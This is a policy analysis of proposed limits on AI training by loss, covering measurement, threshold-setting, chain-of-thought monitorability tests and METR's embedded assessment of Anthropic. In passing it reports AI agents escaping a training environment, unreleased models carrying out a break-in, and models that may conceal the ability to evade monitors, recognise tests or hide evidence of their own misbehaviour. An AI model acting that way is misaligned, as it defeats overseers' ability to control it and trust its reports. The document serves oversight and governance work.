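Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. It begins with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 凤凰网, the November model has a much lower loss than the earlier ones and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, developers can shift its value, and limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

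He supports the first point by comparing loss with the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering and scores 15.5 points higher. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which is more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's version of the index. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

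GPT-4.5 is the most awkward case for a limit on loss, because a rule forbidding models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked it but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable.

These examples come from the period when companies first used reinforcement learning on a large scale, so they may overstate how much a limit on loss would miss today. Pretraining has since become a larger source of progress at OpenAI. The examples still show that capability can rise a lot with no change in loss, and a company that had reached the limit would have a strong incentive to improve its models this way.

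Kaplan's worry about the side effects of a limit fits Pachocki's own warning, in *An Alien Mind*, that hard post-training can distort the good behaviour a model picks up in pretraining. A company that could no longer improve its pretrained model would probably rely more on such training. Lorica also notes that companies could use the wait to find better training methods. Once the limit was lifted, they could make a larger jump than they would have made without it.

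Kaplan proposes combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He chose them to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He also offers to share data with OpenAI and other companies.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, summarizes Kaplan's reply as saying that OpenAI's brake would not work. Kaplan's own wording is milder. He describes the drawbacks as problems that a complete pacing system would have to mitigate, and Pachocki had already proposed using other measurements alongside loss. The two disagree mostly about how much to rely on loss.

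A combined rule that stopped any model crossing either a loss of 0.89 or an index score of 145 would have applied to both GPT-4.5 and o3 in the example above. However, companies would again have to rely on capability tests, which have wide margins of error. Kaplan's other two measures are even less settled, because a model that is good at evading monitoring may also hide that skill from its testers.

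### How much a cap on loss would slow progress

Kaplan's pairs show that models can improve at a constant loss, but not how quickly they usually do. Vladimir Ivanov, working at the research group Aether, estimated the usual rate from 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters the public can download. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for the available computer.

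The method has four steps:

1. Measure the loss of each underlying pretrained model on web text, code and miscellaneous material, all of it written after the models' training data ends.
2. Convert the losses to a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.
3. Fit an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and its release date.
4. Compare the yearly gain at a fixed loss with the total yearly gain of the best open-weight models.

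The equation has the form:

index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The value of c is the yearly gain when the loss doesn't change. Ivanov puts it at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year in total, so c is 52% of the total gain, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. The choice of text made little difference to the result. Restricting the data to a single company changed it more, but still within the margin of error.

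If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap on loss would roughly halve the speed of progress. Over two years, the best models would gain about 14 points on the index instead of 27. Each year under the cap would delay progress by a little less than six months, but capability would keep rising. Ivanov adds that half speed would still be better than doing nothing, and might even be the right amount of slowdown.

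Ivanov says "at most" half, and is not sure that the result applies to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, especially under a cap. The 19 models come from a period when developers were free to improve both pretraining and post-training. If a cap prevented companies from improving pretraining, they would put more people and computing power into post-training, and gains at a fixed loss would probably come faster. The slowdown would then be smaller than the estimate.

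Other effects could work in the opposite direction. Makers of open-weight models can train them on the outputs of stronger closed models, so some of the gain at a fixed loss may come from better pretraining of those closed models. A cap that also held back the closed models would reduce that part of the gain. Post-training may also yield less and less as developers keep building on the same pretrained model. The 52% is based on only 19 models and no example of an actual cap, so it is a useful starting point but not a forecast.

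### Comparing scores from different companies

Applying the same limit to every company would require a common scale, which companies don't have yet. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code. Faisal reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. A score of 0.76 at both companies would not mean their models were equally good, because one company's code may be more repetitive and so easier to predict.

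Different tokenizers cause a separate problem, even when companies use the same text. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of code. (A byte is the space that one ordinary letter takes up in a computer file.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Total loss | 200 | 190 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.274 |

Model A appears better because its loss per token is lower. But Model B made fewer predictions and had a smaller total error, so it would compress the code into less space. Measuring in bits per byte corrects for this:

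bits per byte = loss per token × number of tokens / (number of bytes × log 2)

This unit removes the effect of the tokenizer, but companies would still have to use the same dataset for their scores to be comparable. They would also have to agree on details of the test, such as how much preceding text the model sees before each prediction, since more context makes the next token easier to guess.

Ivanov's study placed 19 models on a single scale, using the same texts and a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, which suggests that a shared scale is technically feasible. Closed models would be harder to include because outsiders would need access to the pretrained model and its probabilities, and companies normally offer customers only the finished product.

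A shared dataset could still favour some companies. A model trained on a lot of medical text would predict medical articles well without being more capable in general. Mixing many kinds of text reduces this problem. Ivanov found that scores on the three broad mixtures agreed closely with one another, but scores on individual datasets did not always agree as well.

The test text also has to stay out of the training data, or a model could score well by memorizing it. This rules out a fixed public dataset. The dataset could be kept secret, but someone would have to be chosen to look after it. Testers could also use new text each year, as long as they rescored the old models on it. Without rescoring, nobody could tell whether a lower loss came from a better model or an easier text.

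thezvi argues that scores don't need to be comparable between companies at first, because the most important information is how the loss changes from one model to the next within the same family. Each company could promise not to go more than, say, 0.05 below its current loss until its monitoring improved. But 0.05 could be a large advance on one company's data and a small one on another's. The rule would also preserve the leader's advantage, because a company that was behind would have to stop at a lower level of capability. Such a rule might suit a voluntary experiment, but competitors would have good reason to object if it became permanent.

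### Incentives to distort the score

Companies now have good reason to measure loss accurately, because they use it to plan their research. Under a limit on loss, they would gain by making a model look weaker than it is, as they would under a cap on test scores. Kaplan notes that the way a company organises its training and the format of the evaluation can both change the measured loss. Ivanov adds that, in principle, a model can have a terrible score and still be extremely capable, because log-perplexity penalises very low probabilities so heavily. The 52% estimate does not account for this.

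A company could also shift some of a model's learning from pretraining to a later stage that the limit does not cover. A workable rule would therefore have to define where pretraining ends and which version of the model to test.

Inspectors could look for models that are unusually capable for their loss. Finding one would be a reason to investigate but not proof of cheating, because successful reinforcement learning produces the same pattern. For example, o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, when there was no limit to evade.

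## Choosing the number and the conditions for raising it

Even with an agreed way to measure log-perplexity, AI companies or regulators would have to choose a number and decide what a developer must show before going past it. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define these thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024).

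### Four ways to choose a value

| Where the limit goes | Evidence needed | Value judgement | Who makes the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above today's best model | Scores of all leading models, released or not | Today's risks are acceptable but larger ones are not | Whoever picks the date |
| At a forecast of dangerous ability | Test results from several generations of models | Which abilities are too dangerous | In practice, mostly the companies that hold the data |
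| At an accepted level of risk | Estimates of how likely and how severe the harm is | How much risk the benefits justify | Regulators, ideally after public consultation |
| Where people can no longer monitor the model | Tests of how often monitors miss misbehaviour | How many misses are tolerable | The companies, unless a regulator sets a minimum |

Setting a limit just above today's best model doesn't require knowing which ability will turn out to be dangerous. Aguirre chose 10²⁷ FLOP this way. The number is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on when it was chosen, and at first it holds back only the leaders while others catch up. LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, would go further and stop all training until developers have agreed on rules.

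A regulator could base the limit on a forecast of the level at which concerning abilities will appear. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, so a cautious regulator might set the limit at 0.70. But in the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what those abilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them today. Abilities that appear suddenly are also difficult to forecast. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break into AISI's Zero Energy network, so forecasters had no trend from which to predict GPT-6 Astra's success.

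Other industries often start from the risk itself. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

To apply this approach to AI, Koessler and colleagues would first define an acceptable risk and then map the ways a model could cause harm. Analysts would use this map to work out at which capabilities the risk becomes too high without further safeguards, and those capabilities would become the threshold.

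Suppose a regulator accepts an added 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a successful biological attack and expects 20 serious attempts a year. An AI model may then raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 0.005 percentage points, or one extra success in 20,000 attempts. No realistic experiment could detect such a small effect. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 2 to 200, the permitted increase ranges from 0.05 to 0.0005 percentage points.

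Because risk estimates are this unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want the estimates to inform capability thresholds but not determine them, and warn that a strict risk limit would reward companies for producing low estimates. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on safeguards, and how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. The other methods still involve these decisions. For example, a cap just above today's best model also accepts some level of risk, without requiring anyone to state it.

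Altman and Brockman would base the first threshold on how well people can monitor a model. This addresses their main concern, losing control, more directly than a prediction score does. However, a developer can't test monitoring until the model is at least partly trained. A limit on loss or compute could stop the training run earlier, so the two kinds of threshold work better together.

### An example with a limit of 0.70

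How long OpenAI would take to get from 0.76, roughly its level when the major mathematical results began, to a limit of 0.70 depends on which of the two rates estimated by Cotra and Denain continues:

| Yearly fall in log-perplexity | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 | Progress equal to an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 (since February 2026) | 4.6 months | 23 days |
| 0.022 (before then) | 2.7 years | 5.5 months |

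Counting from late November 2026, OpenAI would reach the limit in April 2027 at the faster rate and in August 2029 at the slower one. It might reach it sooner because, according to thezvi, it has an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra.

Progress also comes in steps. gw puts the two most recent large pretraining efforts at OpenAI five to six months apart. If loss falls by 0.156 a year, it falls by 0.065 to 0.078 in that time, which is more than the distance to the limit. The next model's loss could therefore drop from 0.76 to about 0.69 in one step. To comply, OpenAI would have to plan a smaller run or stop a larger one early. This is practical with a limit on loss, because developers can measure loss at any point during pretraining.

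The limit also needs a safety margin. Suppose the measured loss has a standard error of 0.01, and a regulator wants to be 95% sure that the true loss has not fallen below 0.70. The developer would have to stop at a measured loss of about 0.716, giving up 39 days of progress at the faster rate or nine months at the slower rate.

Whether 95% is the right level of confidence depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so the regulator can't decide it from statistics alone. If going past the danger point does 19 times as much harm as stopping equally far short of it, 95% confidence minimizes expected harm. If it does 99 times as much, the best level is 99%, and the developer has to stop at 0.723.

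Estimating where the danger begins is much harder than measuring the loss. If the regulator's estimate of 0.70 for the danger point has a standard error of 0.03, the combined standard error is about 0.032. A 95% margin then puts the limit at 0.752, which OpenAI would reach in less than three weeks at the faster rate. With uncertainty this large, a limit based on a forecast is almost the same as one based on today's best model.

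A limit that is too strict delays medical and scientific benefits, blocks models that would have done no harm, and gives companies more reason to look for loopholes. One that is too loose allows a dangerous model before the safeguards are ready. A regulator can relax a strict limit later, but it can't recover stolen copies of a model or make people forget how to build it. That favours a wide safety margin at first, although the deaths of people waiting for a treatment are irreversible too.

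### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar measurement problem with nuclear weapons. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in July 1974, banned underground tests of more than 150 kilotons after 31 March 1976. Neither country could measure the other's explosions on site, so each had to estimate their size from seismic waves.

An explosion of a given size produces stronger or weaker seismic waves depending on its depth and the rock around it. Estimates for North Korea's nuclear test of September 2017, for example, range from about 50 to 400 kilotons. Under a limit of 150 kilotons, the test would be permitted according to some of those estimates and a serious violation according to others. In the 1980s, the US government said the Soviet Union had probably violated the limit, but many seismologists thought the official method overestimated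 the size of Soviet tests because the rock beneath the Soviet and American test sites differed.

To deal with these errors, the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because weapon designers could not predict the size of an explosion exactly. They also agreed to exchange geological data and past test results so that each could calibrate its instruments. In 1988, each country also measured an explosion at the other's test site.

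A later protocol gave each side the right to measure on site any test planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed, although both governments had said in 1976 that they would respect the limit in the meantime.

An AI agreement could copy the 50-kiloton rule, which triggered better measurement well below the cap. With a limit of 0.70, for example, outsiders might start checking a company's figures at 0.75. The agreement should also specify what happens after a small overshoot, such as a score of 0.695, so that it does not lead to a dispute about bad faith.

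A limit on AI training is harder to verify than the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests, because seismometers can detect a large explosion from another continent, but a training run sends out no such signal. The 150-kiloton limit was also permanent, so the two governments never had to agree on conditions for raising it.

### Training, internal use or sale

The treaty restricted testing but let both countries keep the larger weapons they already had. A limit on AI could likewise apply to only part of what a company does with a model:

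| What the limit forbids above the threshold | What the company may still do | Main risks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Train any model and use it internally | Theft, escape, and AI-led research on stronger models |
| Internal use and sale | Train a model, store it and test it in isolation | Theft, and escape during training or tests |
| Training | Build and use models below the threshold | Better post-training of permitted models |

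The case against a limit on sales alone became stronger on 24 November 2026, when Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills wrote that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

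The sources are anonymous, and the report doesn't give the share of employees who hold these views. But some of the risk from unreleased models is already publicly known. Mills notes that such models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. A ban on selling them would not have prevented it.

A sales limit could encourage companies to keep their best models to themselves. Staff at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Mills describes a possible arrangement in which the companies would offer outsiders products for business, science or mathematics but keep the strongest models in-house. A rule against selling access to a model might not cover a company that used the model to design a drug and then sold the drug.

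Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company's responsibility starts in training. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. If those requirements delayed only the release, the internal risks would remain. But OpenAI has also acted before the release stage. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment, according to Constantin.

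A limit on internal use would have to distinguish between purposes. Amodei's proposed waiting period, for example, would block research on more capable models but allow safety research. A ban on training avoids this problem and covers the most risks, but it prevents researchers from studying a dangerous model under controlled conditions.

A regulator could set a different number for each stage. It might allow training down to a loss of 0.70, general internal use down to 0.73, and sale down to 0.76. Safety researchers would then have time to study each new model before others could use it. This would require good security, because thieves could steal the model as soon as it existed.

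### What a developer would have to show

Pachocki's example of a milestone for raising the first limit is a successor to monitoring the chain of thought. Other measures that companies have published or proposed could serve as milestones too:

| Possible milestone | What the developer would show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| High scores on monitorability tests | Monitors catch nearly all misbehaviour with few false alarms | The model may recognise the tests |
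| A successor to chain-of-thought monitoring | Monitors work even when the model writes no reasoning down | Testers need cases in which they already know what the model was doing |
| Little ability to evade monitoring | The model fails when testers tell it to hide its actions | The model may conceal the skill |
| Enough human oversight | People review a set share of the actions that monitors flag | Reviewers may not understand the work |

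Requiring enough human oversight would mean a large change at Anthropic, where people now review only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that an automated system flags.

The most developed tests are those in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. The monitor is usually another AI model. OpenAI ran 13 evaluations in 24 environments, using three kinds of test:

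- **Intervention tests.** Researchers change something in the agent's environment, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell why the agent's behaviour changed.
- **Process tests.** The agent solves a problem that has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one it used.
- **Outcome tests.** Researchers already know whether the agent's output has some property, such as a cheat in a piece of code, and check whether the monitor can predict it.

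*Monitoring monitorability*, OpenAI's technical paper on these tests, combines two results into one score:

score = share of misbehaviour caught × share of good behaviour cleared

A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5), and a perfect one scores 1. OpenAI has released data and code so that other developers can report the same measure, although some of the tests rely on private or restricted data.

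A milestone should not use this score alone. A monitor that catches 95% of misbehaviour and clears 90% of good behaviour scores 0.855, and so does one that catches 90% and clears 95%. If a company's agents took a billion actions a month, roughly the scale at Anthropic, and 10,000 were harmful, the first monitor would miss 500 of those and raise about 100 million false alarms, while the second would miss 1,000 and raise about 50 million. A regulator would have to set separate standards for misses and false alarms.

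Proving that a monitor rarely misses misbehaviour is also difficult. Even if the monitor catches every case, testers need about 300 cases of misbehaviour to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%. If the model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, collecting 300 cases takes about 300,000 runs. OpenAI notes that better-behaved models produce fewer cases for these tests. Testers could instruct a model to misbehave, but a monitor that catches those cases might still miss misbehaviour that arises naturally.

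The results can also go out of date quickly. In December 2025, OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models fairly easy to monitor and saw little decline over two large reinforcement learning runs, but warned that much larger runs could change this. If passing those tests had been the only requirement, a company could have moved on to a stronger model. Nine months later, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, argues that people should already have lost much of their confidence in the monitors, on which OpenAI still relies.

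For this reason, passing a test once should not lift the limit permanently. Developers could repeat the tests on each new model and return to the previous limit if a model failed. Even repeated testing would not satisfy Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Davidmanheim's post that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that such a method is unlikely soon. If he is right, a limit that can be raised only on strong evidence of safety would in practice stay in place for years.

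OpenAI's experiments offer one way to make monitoring easier. The company trained a family of models whose pretraining compute differed by up to a factor of about 100. In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. The smaller model needed more inference compute, and OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax". Before raising a limit, a regulator could require companies to use smaller models that reason for longer, despite the extra compute.

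This finding supports limiting pretraining in particular, because capability that comes from longer reasoning leaves more text to inspect. Kaplan's concerns about reinforcement learning are a reason against singling out pretraining. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. OpenAI trained each model in its experiment only once and measured capability only in mathematics, science and coding, so the case for favouring longer reasoning is still weak. Even if the limit applies only to pretraining, a company should also have to show that its reinforcement learning is safe.

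### Whether progress would build up under a limit

Another objection is that chips and research ideas will accumulate while a limit holds, creating what researchers call an overhang, and cause a sudden jump when the limit is lifted. If the compute available for the largest training runs continued to grow fivefold a year and methods became six times as efficient, a developer could use 30 times as much effective compute after a year's halt. Without the halt, the developer might have made the same increase in two steps of about 5.5 times each, and people would have had time to adapt after the first.

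OpenAI's recent history may be an example, if gw is right that a pretraining backlog explains the sudden fall in its models' loss. But the capability indexes didn't change trend at that point, so this case supports the idea that pretraining progress can build up, without showing that releasing it makes overall capability jump.

Supporters of limits can give a good reply, that the limit should be raised in small steps. If the next limit after 0.70 were 0.68, no developer could legally go below 0.68, however many chips it had saved. The stockpile would only let it get there faster, perhaps in a single training run. A regulator would have to finish its checks before each increase, because there might be little time afterwards.

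A halt might also slow the accumulation of chips and new methods. Companies would have less reason to buy chips for training, and they couldn't test new methods in the large runs the limit forbids. This would probably reduce the overhang but not remove it, since companies would still buy chips to serve customers and could later use them for training.

The limit could also cover research. Stein-Perlman considers restrictions on individual models a bad way to slow AI and prefers caps on compute, followed by delays before companies may use new models. A cap on research compute would let fewer advances accumulate, but researchers could still develop ideas that need few experiments.

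Even if a jump returned capability to where it would have been without the limit, safety researchers would have had extra time to work with weaker models. Whether that is worth a more sudden change later depends on how much they achieve during the halt and whether the limit lasts long enough for them to finish. Stein-Perlman warns that China could steal the accumulated research and end the slowdown suddenly. Protecting model weights better would not be enough to prevent this, because a thief could use a new training method without taking any model.

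## Checking compliance inside an AI company

Raising a limit in small steps works only if someone can confirm at each step that a company is still within it. Most of the evidence is on the company's own computers, and what an inspector needs to see there depends on which quantity the limit restricts.

| What the limit restricts | Evidence an inspector needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chip inventory, job records, code and settings of large jobs | Records show how long chips ran more clearly than what they were doing |
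| Text prediction | The pretrained checkpoint and a secret text to run it on | The company chooses which checkpoint to hand over |
| Test results | Checkpoints with safeguards off, plus tools and enough compute | Weak testing or a model that underperforms gives a low score |
| AI's share of research | Samples of tasks, agents' transcripts, code records | There is no agreed unit, and the company often does the grading |
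| Use of a new model during a waiting period | Access logs and the date staff first got the model | The purpose of each use is hard to establish |

### Compute logs and checkpoints

Large clusters run a scheduler, a program that assigns chips to jobs and records how many chips each job used and for how long. An inspector can add up these records and compare the total with what the cluster could have done. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and runs them at 40% of that speed. The chips can perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days. If the records account for only 90% of that, the missing tenth is enough for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold. But a year of such gaps would total only about an eighth of Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. Imperfect records could therefore be enough to enforce a high cap, but not to detect every training run that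 reaches a low threshold.

The inspector also has to check that the company described its jobs accurately. Picking chip-hours at random and examining whichever job was using them works better than picking jobs at random. If a forbidden training run took a tenth of the computing, an inspector who picked 30 chip-hours would find it 96% of the time. But the same run may be only one of 10,000 jobs, and a random sample of 300 jobs would include it only 3% of the time. Financial auditors use much the same method as chip-hour sampling when they sample invoices by value.

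The logs need protection from AI systems as well as from staff. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems could hide evidence of their own misbehaviour, and wanted companies to treat the tools that record agents' actions as security-critical infrastructure. Checks built into the chips could provide a separate total to compare with the logs.

An inspector who sees only the finished model is too late to enforce a limit on training or internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the Hugging Face break-in as an example. The problem arose much earlier in development, so no test of the final checkpoint could have caught it. An inspector would also need earlier checkpoints and a record of when each one went into use. A cryptographic fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Comparing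 fingerprints can confirm that the model under test is the one staff are using.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The closest existing example of a compliance inspection inside an AI company is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. The assessment did not test compliance with a limit.

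From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes METR's own list of the data, which also includes forecasts for a future model and measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning.

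METR had unusually good access, but it learned about the unreleased models only from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the models itself. Anthropic could also decline individual requests.

METR's main calculation found that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR could place an unreleased model on the timeline by the day most employees got access to it. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic understated its earlier scores or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks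 than other companies' models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. If a law had limited the acceleration to 1.5 times, the team could not have determined from this evidence whether Anthropic was complying, even after 11 weeks inside the company.

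METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Records of the speed-up also differ widely depending on what they measure:

| What the record measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|
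| How much faster staff felt the strongest internal model made their own work, October 2026 | 12× |
| Code merged per contributor per day, second quarter of 2026, compared with 2021–2024 | 8× |
| A researcher's total output, inferred from the code record | More than 2× |
| Growth of AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9× |

The figure of 12 comes from informal emoji polls of staff on Slack, and Brinsa notes that METR treated it as very loose evidence. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) inferred the gain in total output by assuming that new code is as good and as concise as old code, and others at METR disagree with the result. The gaps between the figures are plausible, since someone who writes code eight times as fast still has to wait for training runs. But a limit on the speed of AI-led research would have to specify which record to use, and whether a company was breaking the law could depend on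 that choice.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. The private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

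The public wording was consistent with the private estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2. An inspector would need this information about a company near a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

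### What the redactions cost

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted information. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the missing details made the assessment harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended removing them because they had commercial value and competitors could use them to speed up. The second reason should matter even to people who want AI to slow down.

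Nobody else can test METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible readings, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have read it differently. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Redactions have mattered less in other assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from redactions it pointed out in the text. Redactions probably mattered less here partly because a weakness in a monitoring system is less useful to a competitor than data on how quickly training methods are improving. Confidentiality is therefore a bigger problem for limits on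 efficiency or research speed than for rules about monitoring.

A regulator can review evidence that is kept secret from the public. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full METR report and supports a subpoena to get it. A second team of evaluators with the same access could also check METR's reasoning without publishing the data. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for time limits on redactions. Such limits would suit information about training methods, which loses much of its commercial value as newer methods replace them.

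METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. The split is one of Anthropic's three published measures of pace, and the company considers compute one of the easiest inputs to verify.

### Embedded evaluators in practice

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. METR tried this first in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case that summer, when METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging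 Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or directly see the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Both companies have since made broader arrangements. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

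The terms differ between evaluators. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and may set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study models' internal workings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which is closer to consulting than to inspection.

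Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. That right is valuable because inspectors often learn from conversations that the records are incomplete.

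Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. The difference matters for any limit on training, because an evaluator who sees one selected run can check it but can't confirm that the company has no others. Charnock and colleagues list checking compliance with pacing commitments as a possible future task for embedded evaluators, but their immediate recommendations concern monitoring, security controls and alignment.

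**Payment and independence.** METR accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, though it does receive free access and tokens from them. Donors fund it, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Accenture's arrangement is much larger and more commercial. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It also acknowledges there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

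The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have no other significant business with the company they assess and to receive no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture, which helps businesses and governments use AI, would meet the first condition only if its other dealings with Anthropic were small.

An evaluator that refuses payment can still have conflicts of interest. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which depends on their invitations. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the evaluators and guaranteeing their access.

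Companies are right to worry about security, because every outsider with an employee's access is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on the company's premises reduces the risk, because the company can then control what they take away.

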